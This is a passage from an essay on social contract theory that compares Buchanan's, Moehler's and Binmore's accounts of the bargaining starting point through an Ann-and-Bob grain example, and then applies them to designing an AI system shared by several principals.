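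When someone wants to impose a better arrangement, Buchanan asks who would impose it and where they would get the right. If some outside power can take 5 of a person's 10 units whenever it likes, she never really owned 10. He concludes that a government breaks the contract when it changes basic rights without agreement, even if a majority approves. Past wrongs do not remove the need for consent. Buchanan says people must evaluate the status quo as if it were a legitimate contract, whatever its history, though they may find that it fails the test.

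Buchanan is right that accepting a starting point differs from approving of it. But his rule also lets those who benefit from the status quo block any change to it. One can recognize that Ann now has 8 bushels without holding that every change requires her consent.

Buchanan considers what happens if the people whom existing rights favour refuse to adjust them. A sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights, and it then becomes the agent of those people. He warns that this invites disorder or revolution, which would lead to a new natural distribution and eventually a new contract. The warning gives rulers a reason to compromise only if they are vulnerable.

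### The contract between the strong and the weak

Buchanan had already considered an extreme case in the fourth chapter (reproduced on Econlib). Some people may be strong enough to kill others but prefer to let them work and seize what they produce. Buchanan writes that the two sides might then agree to something like a slave contract. The weak would produce goods for the strong and keep "something over and above bare subsistence", which they might be unable to secure in anarchy. Both sides would also spend less on attack and defence.

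Buchanan claims that such a contract would define rights, as other contracts do, and could leave both parties better off than continued violence would. He admits that this may seem a "somewhat tortuous" way to interpret slavery, and says he includes it to make his framework fully general.

Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, traces the slavery contract through Buchanan's later work and finds that he never defended slavery morally. In 2003 Buchanan wrote that slavery plainly violates basic norms of fairness. He also rejected the idea that people enter it voluntarily. The political theorist Carole Pateman objected that a contract between unequal people would create a society of masters and slaves. Meadowcroft answers that Buchanan meant to show this connection between people's initial inequality and the terms they reach.

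Buchanan also saw a practical use for the description. A slave who controls even a little of his own effort has something to trade, so he and his master might agree on improvements. Someone with no control would be like a clock, and there would be nothing to negotiate. Buchanan explained that people regard the slave contract as different from other contracts because it offers no way out. He then played down the difference by arguing that citizens of a democracy cannot easily escape the demands of a majority either. This comparison ignores most of what a slave loses, including the freedom to choose his work and to vote.

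Gauthier had argued that slaves would stop serving once their masters stopped coercing them. Buchanan replied in 1988 that coercion has to be measured against a feasible alternative. If a master would capture anyone who tried to live independently, then independence isn't feasible, and there is no benchmark by which to call the slave coerced. Oddly, this implies that the more thoroughly a master cuts off a slave's alternatives, the less the master can be said to coerce him. The threat of capture is what people mean by coercion here, even if Buchanan is right about what the slave can achieve under it.

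### Meadowcroft's right of exit

Meadowcroft's main criticism is that Buchanan's theory cannot distinguish an exchange that both parties want from one that a person accepts under threat of violence. The problem becomes serious when Buchanan's account of how rights arise is combined with his rule that changing rights requires the consent of everyone who holds them. If the slave contract gives owners rights, slaveowners can veto abolition.

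Buchanan never discussed abolition in these terms, and he did allow reformers to overrule unreasonable people, by which he meant those who oppose a change that would benefit everyone or leave their own rights alone. But slaveowners would lose something they legally own, so reformers would have to buy their consent. If the owners refused to sell, the slaves would remain enslaved under Buchanan's rule. Britain's 1833 act abolishing slavery in most of its colonies granted the owners compensation. Meadowcroft thinks such a payment might be defensible as the least bad option if it prevents a war, though it rewards the people who did wrong.

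Buchanan's idea of renegotiation expectations offers a partial answer. He says a government earns legitimacy by keeping most people's rights within those expectations, so a state that enforced slavery against people who could now obtain much better terms would lose its claim to obedience. But this helps only slaves who have become stronger. If slaves are still as weak as before, a new negotiation would produce another slave contract, so their present position is within renegotiation expectations.

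Meadowcroft proposes adding a right of exit, by which anyone may leave an arrangement they find intolerable. He takes the idea from Nozick and from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who imagined a liberal society as an archipelago of communities that people are free to leave. One then judges whether an exchange is free by asking whether people would stay if they could leave.

How much the right to leave would help Bob depends on what he could do after leaving. If he could grow 6 bushels elsewhere, he would reject both (10, 3) and (8, 5). If he could grow only 2, he would stay at (10, 3), and the arrangement would count as free even though Ann's strength had determined its terms. He would do better if he could use the right before the bargain. If he would have 2 bushels after leaving and Ann would have 3, they would bargain from (3, 2) and agree on (7, 6). So it matters whether exit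 is only a test of existing arrangements or also sets the disagreement point. It also matters whether Bob may take his grain with him, which a right to leave doesn't settle.

Buchanan would have objected that any right people hold before they agree to it imposes someone's values on them. He similarly complained that Nozick assumed rights without explaining where they came from. Meadowcroft tries to answer by deriving the right of exit from Buchanan's own account of human beings. According to Buchanan, people can imagine becoming different from what they are, and they want the liberty to change. They also constantly recognize one another's claims without any formal contract, as when they wait their turn in a supermarket queue. Buchanan is willing to call the theft of a wallet in Central Park coercion because everyone, including the thief, accepts that the wallet belonged to the victim.

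These observations don't by themselves establish a right of exit, because Bob's wanting to leave doesn't show that Ann must let him. The wallet example depends on the thief accepting that the wallet belongs to his victim, but a slaveowner typically denies that the slave owns himself.

Buchanan values agreement because it shows whether an arrangement gives people what they want, and this gives Meadowcroft a stronger reply. If Bob agrees only because Ann will hurt him otherwise, his agreement shows little more than that he prefers the arrangement to being hurt. On this argument, a right of exit does not add a new value to Buchanan's theory, because his own test works only if people have that right. I think this succeeds against Buchanan when he uses agreement to judge institutions. It does not apply when he is only predicting what Ann and Bob will sign, but then he cannot use their signatures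 to recommend the result.

### Moehler's basic minimum

Michael Moehler lets bargaining power determine more of the outcome. In *Minimal Morality* (2018), he proposes a social contract with two levels. The first is for people who share moral ideals, and *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019) describes it as a rich set of practices and common values. The second is for people whose moral disagreements are so deep that they can appeal only to prudence, and who may otherwise resort to violence. Moehler says they should begin from at least a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and divide the rest according to bargaining power. *Moral Community and Moral Order* uses this structure to develop Buchanan's theory, adding a minimum standard for disputes that a community's fuller contract does not resolve.

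Suppose Bob's cost of effort is 8, so the ordinary bargain gives him 3 bushels, but he needs 4 to live. Moehler's rule raises his starting point from 0.11 to 4. With Ann's still at 7.11, the surplus is 1.89, and Ann ends up with about 8.06 bushels and Bob with about 4.94. Securing Bob's needs leaves Ann with nearly 2 bushels less than the ordinary bargain would, but still more than she would get by fighting.

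Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone*, argue that a strong party in Ann's position would rather fight. They read Moehler's rule as first setting aside enough of the disputed goods to bring the weak party up to the minimum, and then also counting the minimum as his starting point when dividing the rest. For Ann and Bob, this takes the whole gap of 3.89 bushels out of Ann's share and leaves her with 6.11, less than the 7.11 she would get from raiding. Their proof is valid on that reading, but the rule can also mean that the minimum replaces Bob's disagreement payoff. Ann then gives up only half the gap and prefers peace as long as the minimum is below 5.89.

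Ann still needs a reason to accept 8.06 when the ordinary bargain would give her 10. Moehler's reason is that people without enough to live on will use violence. Messina and Wiens reply that even an inadequate share is better for the weak party than fighting. Their reply is correct if, as they assume, every bushel is worth the same to Bob. It is less convincing if he will starve on 3 bushels and has little to lose by gambling on a fight. If Ann believes he will fight for anything less than 4, she is choosing between 8.06 and 7.11, so it is prudent for her to guarantee the minimum.

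If Bob needs only 2 bushels, the ordinary bargain already meets his needs by giving him 3, but Moehler's rule would still start him at 2 and raise his final share to 3.94. Moehler defends this by saying that rational people have a fundamental interest in starting from a position that meets their basic needs. Messina and Wiens object that ordinary instrumental rationality requires no particular starting point, only that people do as well as they can given what others will do. They also show that if the parties meet repeatedly and only have to coordinate on a division, any fixed split that both prefer to fighting can be stable. For Ann and Bob, that includes every division of the 13 bushels that gives Ann more than 7.11 and Bob more than 0.11, so selecting Moehler's division requires something besides rationality.

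So the minimum does seem to bring in a moral premise when Bob is neither hungry nor dangerous. Moehler also relies on Hobbes's idea that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. This idea is about power rather than morality, but Buchanan designed his theory to work without it. *The Weak Principle of Universalization and the Vulnerable* (2019) examines how well Moehler's principle protects people with little bargaining power, including those whose position past injustice has made worse. At (8.06, 4.94), Bob has enough to live on, but Ann still gets most of the grain because she is better at fighting, regardless of how she gained that advantage.

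Moehler could best reply by appealing to the shifts in power that Buchanan describes. Ann may be strong this year and injured the next, and a minimum would then protect her. If she thinks that likely enough, she has a selfish reason to accept the minimum as insurance, even in years when Bob poses no threat. But slaveowners who expect their descendants to remain in control don't have this reason.

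## Binmore's state of nature: the arrangement already in force

Moehler raises the starting point of anyone who would otherwise go hungry. The game theorist Ken Binmore doubts that theorists should choose starting points at all. In his theory, the state of nature is whatever arrangement people live under when they begin to talk about changing it.

Suppose Ann and Bob have stopped raiding each other. Bob pays Ann a tribute of 2 bushels from each harvest, and she leaves his barn alone, so she has 5 bushels and he has 4. If he stopped paying, they would go back to raiding and he would have 1. If she took the tribute and raided him anyway, he would stop paying and she would drop to 4. Both therefore have a reason to continue without anyone enforcing the arrangement. But they farm separately, and they could raise their total from 9 bushels to 13 by cooperating. If they bargain from (5, 4) and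 split the surplus equally, they end at (7, 6).

### Why Binmore won't choose a starting point

Like Gauthier, Binmore wants to derive morality from bargaining among self-interested people and thinks the bargain needs an impartial setting. He also agrees that ignoring the state of nature is a serious defect in a theory, and he faults Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi for doing so. But he thinks the bargaining situation should make the starting point inevitable, so he rejects Gauthier's use of the proviso to select it.

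This follows from Binmore's rule, applied throughout his theory, of inventing as little as possible about what the parties can do. He illustrates it with a game by the economist Hervé Moulin that leads to the same division as Gauthier's rule. Each player names a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other accepts, a referee holds a lottery that carries out the deal with that probability and otherwise leaves both at the status quo. Binmore asks who organized this game, where the referee came from and why the players obey him. One could ask the same about the proviso. If Ann is collecting tribute, it is unclear who would make her bargain as if she weren't.

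Binmore also doesn't assume that people have powers they lack in the state of nature. If Ann could make one offer and commit herself never to make another, Bob would accept anything above the 4 bushels he already has, and she would end up with almost 9. But nothing in the valley would hold her to that commitment, and Binmore leaves out Nash's threat game for the same reason.

Without such commitments, Bob can reject Ann's offer and make one of his own while they stay at (5, 4). Suppose each values a gain 10 per cent less for every round of waiting. Whoever offers first must then give the other person 90 per cent of what that person would gain by making the next offer. The only division of the 4-bushel surplus that meets this condition in every round gives about 2.11 to the person who offers first and 1.89 to the other. If each round of waiting reduces the value of a gain by only 1 per cent,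 the gains are 2.01 and 1.99, and they approach 2 each as the rounds get shorter.

This assumes that Ann and Bob are equally patient. If Bob discounted the future at twice Ann's rate, she would get two thirds of the surplus and they would end near (7.67, 5.33). Binmore mostly assumes equal patience to keep his examples simple. But someone who has paid tribute for years may be poorer than the person who collected it, and so less able to wait.

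### Exit and impasse

A failure to agree can mean two things. The exit point is what the parties get after one has broken off the talks for good and both have turned to their best alternatives. The impasse point is what they get while they are still talking but have no deal. In a wage negotiation, the workers' exit payoff depends on what other jobs would pay, and their impasse payoff depends on how they live during a strike. Labour economists traditionally used the exit point as the disagreement point. Binmore sees little reason to do this unless the parties can commit to walking out.

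Suppose Bob could leave the valley and get 5 bushels elsewhere. He threatens to go unless Ann gives him more than 6. She can ignore this, because he would be giving up 6 bushels to get 5. If he could get 6.5 elsewhere, he would refuse 6, so she has to match 6.5. But she doesn't have to offer more, because at 6.5 he has no reason to leave, and they agree on (6.5, 6.5).

So the exit point only limits the possible agreements. The parties still measure their gains from the impasse point, and Bob's alternative matters only when it is better than what he would get anyway. The next table compares this with the traditional method, assuming that Ann would have 3 bushels if Bob left.

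| What Bob would get by leaving | Exit only limits the agreement | Exit is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (7, 6) | (6.5, 6.5) |
| 5 | (7, 6) | (5.5, 7.5) |
| 6.5 | (6.5, 6.5) | (4.75, 8.25) |

Binmore uses the same distinction to argue against starting from a Hobbesian war. He describes a firm whose managers and workers are stuck with inefficient practices but would both do much worse if the firm broke up. He compares the break-up to Hobbes's state of nature and says it would be wrong to measure gains from there unless one assumes commitments. He credits Buchanan, who also starts "from here", with insisting on this point. If a permanent return to raiding is Ann and Bob's exit point, then (4, 1) has no effect on the agreement, since both get more at (7, 6). Bob gets one bushel more than he would if the bargaining started from the raids.

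But Ann might also raid as a tactic while the talks continue. In Binmore's wage case, the impasse point is a strike, so the parties have already disrupted the old arrangement. In his case of the firm, everyone carries on as before, so the impasse point is the status quo. He doesn't explain what determines which will happen. If Ann raids Bob until he settles, their payoffs during the talks are (4, 1) and they agree on (8, 5).

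A year of raiding would leave Ann 3 bushels worse off than settling at once for 7, but she would recover them over the next three years. She would not need to commit to raiding in advance, because once both are raiding, neither gains by stopping alone. If Bob expects her to raid, he may simply concede the 8 bushels. So the status quo is an inevitable starting point only if neither party can profit by disrupting it during the talks.

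### Bargaining experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the claim about exit in *An outside option experiment* by comparing two rules. The conventional rule, split-the-difference, uses outside options as the disagreement payoffs. Under their own rule, deal-me-out, an outside option makes no difference unless a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. Deal-me-out performed well by comparison.

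A later experiment supports the same conclusion for agreements that no court enforces. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, describe a hospital that can pay to train one of its doctors. Once trained, she could take a job elsewhere, or she could stay and the hospital could refuse to raise her pay. They assume that people keep their word but find it unpleasant to resist the temptation to break it.

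They tested four models. In two, the parties equalize their gains over what they would have had without a deal. In the other two, called deal-me-out models, the parties equalize their total payoffs where possible, and what they would have had without a deal only affects whether they accept. One model of each kind counts the unpleasantness of temptation as part of what the parties divide. In the other model of each kind, temptation can only make a deal unacceptable. The deal-me-out model with this second treatment of temptation clearly performed best.

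These results support Binmore's treatment of exit, but bear less on his choice of the status quo. Dufwenberg and colleagues count payoffs from zero, where a player is exactly as well off as if the two had never met. That baseline is closer to Gauthier's absence test than to a bargain in which one party already pays the other tribute. A participant might be happy to ignore the other side's alternative job but still object to ignoring a theft.

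Deal-me-out also requires Ann to know what Bob could get elsewhere. If she doesn't, Bob could claim to have a better alternative whether or not he had one, and she might reasonably ignore him. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that if the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, as Ann and Bob can, no procedure that always produces an efficient agreement can make a person's expected payoff depend on the true value of their private alternative. This gives Binmore a practical argument for the status quo, because Ann and Bob can both see how much grain changes hands each autumn but could keep arguing about how Bob would have done without her.

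### Reform in small steps

If nobody enforces agreements, it isn't obvious how Ann and Bob could get from (5, 4) to (7, 6). Each might take the first benefits of the reform and then refuse to continue. Binmore uses the example of two criminals exchanging heroin for money. Either can walk away at any moment with whatever he is holding, so neither will hand everything over first, and they have to make the exchange gradually. Binmore has noticed street traders doing this, with buyer and seller both gripping the money and the merchandise and each slowly letting go of what he is giving up.

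The impasse point stays the same as the heroin changes hands, because an impasse only means that the criminals argue on a street corner and hope no police come by. With the impasse point fixed, the exchange can follow any path that steadily makes both criminals better off.

Reform within a firm is more delicate because managers and workers have to give up old privileges and practices that they may not be able to restore in the same form. If one side stops the reform halfway and demands new talks, the firm settles into a different arrangement, which becomes the new impasse point. The parties will therefore follow a plan only if a fresh bargain at every stage would lead to the result they originally agreed on. Binmore shows that this requires the payoffs to move in a straight line from the old ones to the new ones.

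Ann and Bob's example shows why. If the first stage of reform takes them from (5, 4) to (6, 5), the remaining surplus is 2. A new bargain would give each of them 1 more bushel, so they would still end at (7, 6), and neither has a reason to reopen the talks. But suppose the first stage takes them to (6.5, 4), on the understanding that Bob will catch up later. The remaining surplus is then 2.5, and if Ann demands new talks, she and Bob will end at (7.75, 5.25). Bob can foresee this, so he won't agree to the first stage.

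The same result prevents Ann and Bob from settling old wrongs first. If Ann began by cancelling the tribute, they would be at (3, 6), and a new bargain would take them to (5, 8). She would end up with what she has now, and Bob would get the whole benefit of cooperation. She will therefore give up the tribute only as her other gains make up for it, so Bob is in effect buying it out.

Even a gradual exchange needs some trust. In Binmore's simplified version of the drug deal, each step costs the giver one cent and is worth a dollar to the receiver. The seller, who moves last, can finish with $100.01 instead of $100 by keeping the final unit of heroin. The buyer expects this and keeps his last dollar. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so perfectly rational traders never begin. Binmore answers that real people don't care about one cent. If each is satisfied with a payoff very close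 to the best possible, they can complete the deal. He admits that this explains only a small part of a larger puzzle about cooperation, though it is the part his theory needs.

### Agreements that police themselves

Binmore wants the whole social contract to be self-policing in this way, so that people keep it because it is in their interest. He quotes David Hume, who asked what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that people's duties are in their true interest. Gauthier begins his book with the same sentence in order to reject it. Binmore thinks people would often benefit if they could constrain their future choices, but that they can't without something to enforce the constraint. Appealing to natural law doesn't help, since one would still have to explain who polices it.

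If Binmore is right, Gauthier's reason for a non-coercive starting point fails. Gauthier argued that people voluntarily keep only fair agreements, but in Binmore's theory people keep an agreement, fair or unfair, only when they would lose by breaking it. Bob, for example, pays tribute because he would have less if he stopped.

Many other arrangements are just as stable. Ślepowroński (2025), in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, explains that Binmore relies on the folk theorem, a result about repeated games. It implies that if players meet often enough, they can sustain without a contract almost any efficient deal they might have signed in a single game. For Ann and Bob, this covers every division of the 13 bushels that both prefer to raiding. It is therefore rational for them to cooperate, but rationality alone doesn't determine the terms.

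Binmore answers that people use fairness to choose among these terms. He set out the theory in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and a shorter book, *Natural Justice* (2005). Gauthier reviewed the first volume (Gauthier (1995), in *Game Theory and the Social Contract Volume 1*). The economist Robert Sugden, whose earlier work Binmore considered close to his own, reviewed the theory in an article of about thirty pages in the *Economic Journal* (Sugden (2001), in *Ken Binmore's Evolutionary Social Theory*).

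The theory borrows Rawls's original position, in which people bargain behind a veil of ignorance without knowing which member of society they will turn out to be. Rawls used it to judge how a just society would be organized. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, a lecture to the British Academy, Binmore (2007) claims that people already use something like it to settle small matters, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. They do this quickly and without noticing. They don't actually bargain, but they settle on roughly what they would have agreed to behind the veil.

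Binmore traces this habit to the sharing of food. A hunter who doesn't know whether he will catch anything tomorrow gains by agreeing to share with someone else in the same position. He has to imagine himself as either the lucky or the unlucky hunter, and from there it is only one more step to imagining himself as another person. Binmore thinks families shared this way first and people later extended the practice to strangers. Vampire bats also share blood with unrelated neighbours who have fed them in the past, so such insurance can evolve among animals that have no concept of justice.

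### Social indices

Someone behind the veil has to compare being Ann with being Bob, and the utilities describing their separate preferences don't allow this. Binmore therefore introduces social indices, numbers by which people multiply each person's gains before comparing them. The indices come from what he calls empathetic preferences, such as preferring to be Eve wearing a fig leaf rather than Adam eating an apple, given what each likes. Binmore argues that people who grow up in the same culture tend to make such comparisons in the same way.

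Ślepowroński repeats Binmore's example of how much depends on the rule people use. Adam and Eve can meet at any of ten places, and if they fail to meet, he gets 4 and she gets 2. The figures below are their gains over those payoffs at the three places that matter most.

| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
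| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |

With equal indices, equalizing gains selects place 6, and maximizing total gains selects place 8. Ordinary bargaining between equally patient people, with no appeal to fairness, leads to place 7, as Nash's formula predicts.

Someone with an equal chance of being Adam or Eve would expect the largest gain from place 8. But if nobody outside the agreement enforces it, people must still accept it once they learn who they are. Eve would then find that Adam had gained more than twice as much as she did, and she could appeal to the original position again. This makes equal gains a more natural result, and in his 1988 paper Binmore already aimed to defend an egalitarian conclusion like Rawls's.

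In that paper, he promised that his conclusion need not upset even the most committed conservative, and said this would seem less surprising once readers knew how he defined what people divide equally. They equalize their gains after multiplying each person's gain by that person's index. Ślepowroński points out that a small index is an advantage, because its holder needs a larger gain to reach the same product. Suppose Ann's index is 1 and Bob's is 3. A gain of 3 bushels for her counts the same as a gain of 1 bushel for him. If they start from (5, 4), the fair agreement is (8, 5).

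Ann and Bob's terms therefore depend on both the status quo and the indices:

| | Equal indices | Ann's index 1, Bob's index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No tribute, start at (3, 6) | (5, 8) | (6, 7) |
| Tribute of 2, start at (5, 4) | (7, 6) | (8, 5) |

In these figures, the tribute reduces Bob's share of the final division by 2 bushels and the unequal indices reduce it by 1. Together they leave him with 5, the same as he would have got from a bargain that started during the raids.

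### How past force survives in the terms

If Bob gives Ann a tribute of *t* bushels and the indices are equal, they agree on (5 + t, 8 − t), so he never recovers any of it. The size of the tribute is partly an accident. When it began, any amount between 1 and 5 bushels would have left both of them better off than raiding did, and Ann may have got 2 because Bob had a good harvest that year. If Ann expects reform, she also has a reason to push the tribute up before the talks begin.

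The indices are harder to trace. If children in the valley grow up seeing Bob's family pay Ann's, they may come to think people like Bob need less to be content, which would give him a large index. They could all sincerely call (8, 5) fair. Binmore's account allows for this, since he says the indices come from a society's culture and change with it.

Binmore thinks fairness evolved "as a means of balancing power rather than as a substitute for power". In his lecture, he says philosophers commonly assume that it exists to override power, and he reminds his audience that Justice carries a sword as well as scales. A norm that gave Bob more than anyone had the means or the motive to secure for him would be ineffective, however appealing it sounded.

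His evidence shows that a balance of power can be fairly equal. Hunter-gatherers in places as different as Greenland and the Kalahari share food without bosses or social ranks. Binmore thinks they share because the others would punish them if they didn't, rather than out of generosity, since they hoard food when they think they can get away with it. In some groups, someone who thinks a neighbour has too much takes some of it, and if the rest agree with her, the neighbour can't stop her. Nobody in such a group is strong enough to collect tribute from everyone else.

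Ann and Bob are farmers, though, and Binmore limits his claim to people who live purely by foraging. He suspects that there are no universal principles behind the social contracts that arose after people took up agriculture. So even if he is right about foragers, the indices in a farming valley may not be close to equal.

Indices could also adapt to power so completely that fairness made no difference to the outcome. In the meeting example, indices of 2 for Adam and 3 for Eve would make place 7 the fair choice, because his gain of 30 and her gain of 20 would both count as 60. They would reach the same place by bargaining without any idea of fairness. The norm would still save them the trouble of bargaining, but Eve could not use it to ask for anything more.

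Binmore's theory offers Bob even less once the arrangement in force leaves no mutual gains. If he and Ann already share all 13 bushels at (8, 5), he can gain only at her expense, and she won't consent. Binmore accepts this, saying that a morality based on mutual consent can only guide a society from an inefficient arrangement to an efficient one. He admits that this may sound like Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's philosopher who thought everything was for the best. Gauthier's criteria would at least let Bob say the terms are wrong.

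But a status quo has to be stable to count as an equilibrium, and Binmore doubts that a society is stable if large numbers of people lack basic necessities. He asks why the poor should respect the property of the rich if they have the power to resist. This resembles Buchanan's warning that people become less likely to keep contracts as power shifts. The stability requirement helps the poor only where they could cause trouble, so it doesn't help Bob, who pays tribute because he can't.

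As a prediction, this is coherent and probably often right. Ann won't bargain as if she had no tribute, and a theory that assumed she would might get the result wrong. But Binmore also wants to use fairness to guide public policy, and for that purpose the history of the tribute seems to matter. Ślepowroński concludes that even if Binmore describes human fairness correctly, this would not justify egalitarian policies, and that one could use the theory to argue against them.

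Ślepowroński gives two reasons. First, Binmore wants to apply a norm that evolved for small problems to whole societies, although he warns against this in his lecture, saying that people's sense of fairness did not evolve to settle the large problems of a nation state. Second, Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of solving coordination problems, which he would need to do before recommending it to a government.

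Binmore's defenders also appeal to scale. *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* responds to the economist Herbert Gintis, who criticized Binmore's assumptions about human behaviour. It argues that Gintis overlooks both how Binmore's model of human evolution depends on scale and the normative requirements that Binmore sets for his own account. This may be a good defence of the model, but it doesn't show that a norm for sharing food or taking turns can guide a government's decisions about inherited tribute.

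Ślepowroński would keep Binmore's fairness norms but combine them with other coordination mechanisms in what he calls a polycentric order, where no mechanism has priority. One of these mechanisms might be a court with authority to cancel the tribute, and Bob could then bargain from (3, 6). But the court would need enough power to make Ann obey, and Binmore would ask why the people with that power would use it for Bob.

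## An AI system that serves several principals

Suppose Ann and Bob each run an organization and can either build separate AI systems or share one. A shared system would have two principals, the people or organizations on whose behalf it acts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) frames the problem this way, using the examples of two nations that could deploy a very powerful system together and a couple who give their household robot conflicting commands.

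If the parties can't agree on how a shared system should act, they will get separate ones. Critch warns that for two nations, this could mean an arms race in which each has less time to make its system safe. He therefore wants to make bargaining over a shared system easier. If either party refuses to join, nobody will build the shared system, so it will no longer matter whose values it ought to serve.

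### Why weights are not enough

A policy specifies what the machine does after any series of observations. Critch looks for Pareto-optimal policies and shows that each one maximizes a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. Ann and Bob might therefore expect to bargain over the weights.

When the parties hold different beliefs, fixed weights can leave each of them expecting less than they could get. In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. Critch proves that an optimal machine must settle bets of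 this kind by giving more weight over time to whichever party's beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

Critch admits that Pareto optimality is too weak a condition, since a machine that served only one party would meet it. His list of remaining problems begins with the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A party's BATNA is what it expects if the other won't cooperate, which in bargaining theory is its payoff at the disagreement point. A Pareto-optimal policy can leave a party with less than its BATNA.

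Ann and Bob's 13 units show why weights don't solve this problem. Every division of the 13 has the same total, so a machine that weights Ann and Bob equally has no basis for choosing among them. With unequal weights, it would give as much as possible to whoever has the larger weight. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the machine selects a particular outcome. The designer would still have to know which outcome that should be, which depends on where the bargain starts.

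Differences of belief can also affect the starting point, though Critch doesn't discuss this. Suppose Ann expects to get 8 from a race and Bob expects to get 6. These add up to 14, so no division of 13 gives both as much as they expect from the race, even if it would leave them with 4 and 1. They can't settle this disagreement as Alice and Bob settled theirs over the cake, because if they share a machine, the race never happens and nobody learns who was right.

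### What the designer has to know

Gauthier, Buchanan and Binmore developed their theories for people who make rules for one another, so applying them to a shared AI system extends their work. The payoffs carry over easily. Ann and Bob could run separate systems without interfering with each other, or race and sabotage each other's work. They might also already have a contract. Suppose that Bob pays Ann a licence fee of 2 units a year, which he accepted to end an earlier dispute.

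| Without a joint system | Ann and Bob without it | Ann and Bob with it | What the designer must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, no interference | (3, 6) | (5, 8) | How each would do without the other |
| Racing and sabotage | (4, 1) | (8, 5) | How a conflict would turn out |
| The contract now in force | (5, 4) | (7, 6) | What each is entitled to today |

To start from (3, 6), as Gauthier would, the designer has to estimate how each party would have fared without the other. This requires a causal model, because Bob's engineers may have learned from Ann's published research, and Ann may have hired people whom Bob trained.

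Ordinary competition complicates the estimate. Suppose Ann and Bob sell to the same customers, and without the other, Ann would earn 5 and Bob would earn 8. Using these figures, which total 13, as the disagreement point would leave no surplus to divide. Gauthier's proviso doesn't require the designer to use them, because both Ann and Bob earn less in competition than they would alone, so neither has gained at the other's expense. The designer should estimate what both would earn while competing without sabotage, and use the model of absence only to find gains that have to be given back.

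Ann and Bob could both contest the result. Ann might say that Bob's system copies hers, and Bob might say that she would have only 2 units without his former staff. Each has an incentive to make such claims because a higher starting payoff means a larger final share. The claims are also hard to check, since the parties hold most of the evidence and nobody can observe a world in which one of them never existed.

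To find Buchanan's starting point, (4, 1), the designer must predict what each system could do in a conflict, how many resources attack and defence would use, and where the parties would settle. Experts disagree about all of these predictions. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence could completely dominate the losers. They also argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability.

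These two claims would affect the bargain differently. If the loser of a race keeps more than people expect, Bob might have 3 units after losing instead of 1. The starting point would then be (4, 3) and the agreement (7, 6), so Bob gains a unit. A risk of catastrophe that threatens both parties equally makes the joint system more valuable without improving the weaker party's terms. If the risk lowers each party's expected starting payoff by 2 units, the starting point falls to (2, −1) and the surplus rises from 8 to 12, but the agreement is still (8, 5) because an equal split depends only on the difference between the starting payoffs.

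Outsiders can hardly check such a forecast, since it depends on capabilities that both parties keep secret. Critch lists a related problem, that Alice may exaggerate her BATNA so that Bob will concede her a higher priority. Alice could also make the exaggeration true by investing in sabotage. Surrogate goals are another defence against threats, and redirect them towards something the principal doesn't care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence.

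Starting from the contract in force, as Binmore would, is easier. The designer needs a record of who owns the computers, who holds which licences and what each party owes the other, and an auditor or a court can check it. Ann and Bob can still argue about what the licence covers, especially if they signed it before anyone foresaw what a joint system could do. Bob can't object that he signed under pressure, because this starting point takes the contract as it is. The record may also go out of date quickly, for example if a licence expires next year.

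### People without a seat

A joint system would also affect customers, employees and people whose data it uses, none of whom take part in the bargain. Some of the 13-unit surplus may come from them. For example, if Ann and Bob stop competing and raise their prices, their customers pay for part of it. Buchanan used the example of a duopoly to make the same objection to Gauthier.

The proviso could protect outsiders. If Ann had built her system on writers' work in a way that cost them income, she would have to compensate them before bargaining with Bob. But Gauthier thinks people have reason to observe the proviso only towards those they expect to cooperate with, and Ann may not expect to cooperate with the writers.

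A forecast of conflict includes outsiders only if they can join the conflict or disrupt it. The figures 4 and 1 don't include the damage a race would do to bystanders. A record of entitlements protects only people with enforceable legal rights, such as a right to delete their data.

One alternative is to give the people affected a vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, a rule that selects an outcome from people's stated preferences. One of its examples is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. The entity that controls the system, typically a company, doesn't count as a stakeholder. Voting gives weight to people whom Ann and Bob could ignore, and it needs no disagreement point. But a company without a vote can still decline to run the system, so the company's alternatives limit what the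 voters can get.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, protect affected people without votes or bargaining. They use Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. On their view, everyone has a claim to function above a threshold in several distinct areas of life, and a designer can't treat all of these interests as tradable for gains elsewhere. This threshold resembles Moehler's basic minimum, but a person's claim to it doesn't depend on whether they could cause trouble. A designer could add it to any of the three starting points. A strict contractarian would ask why Ann and Bob should accept it, since their own interests may not give them a reason.

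### What recent proposals start from

*MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that work for different principals, points out that someone with a single principal can always ask that principal to decide, but nobody has the authority to settle a dispute between agents of several independent principals. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a single agent whose actions may help some of its users and harm others needs new training objectives and tests.

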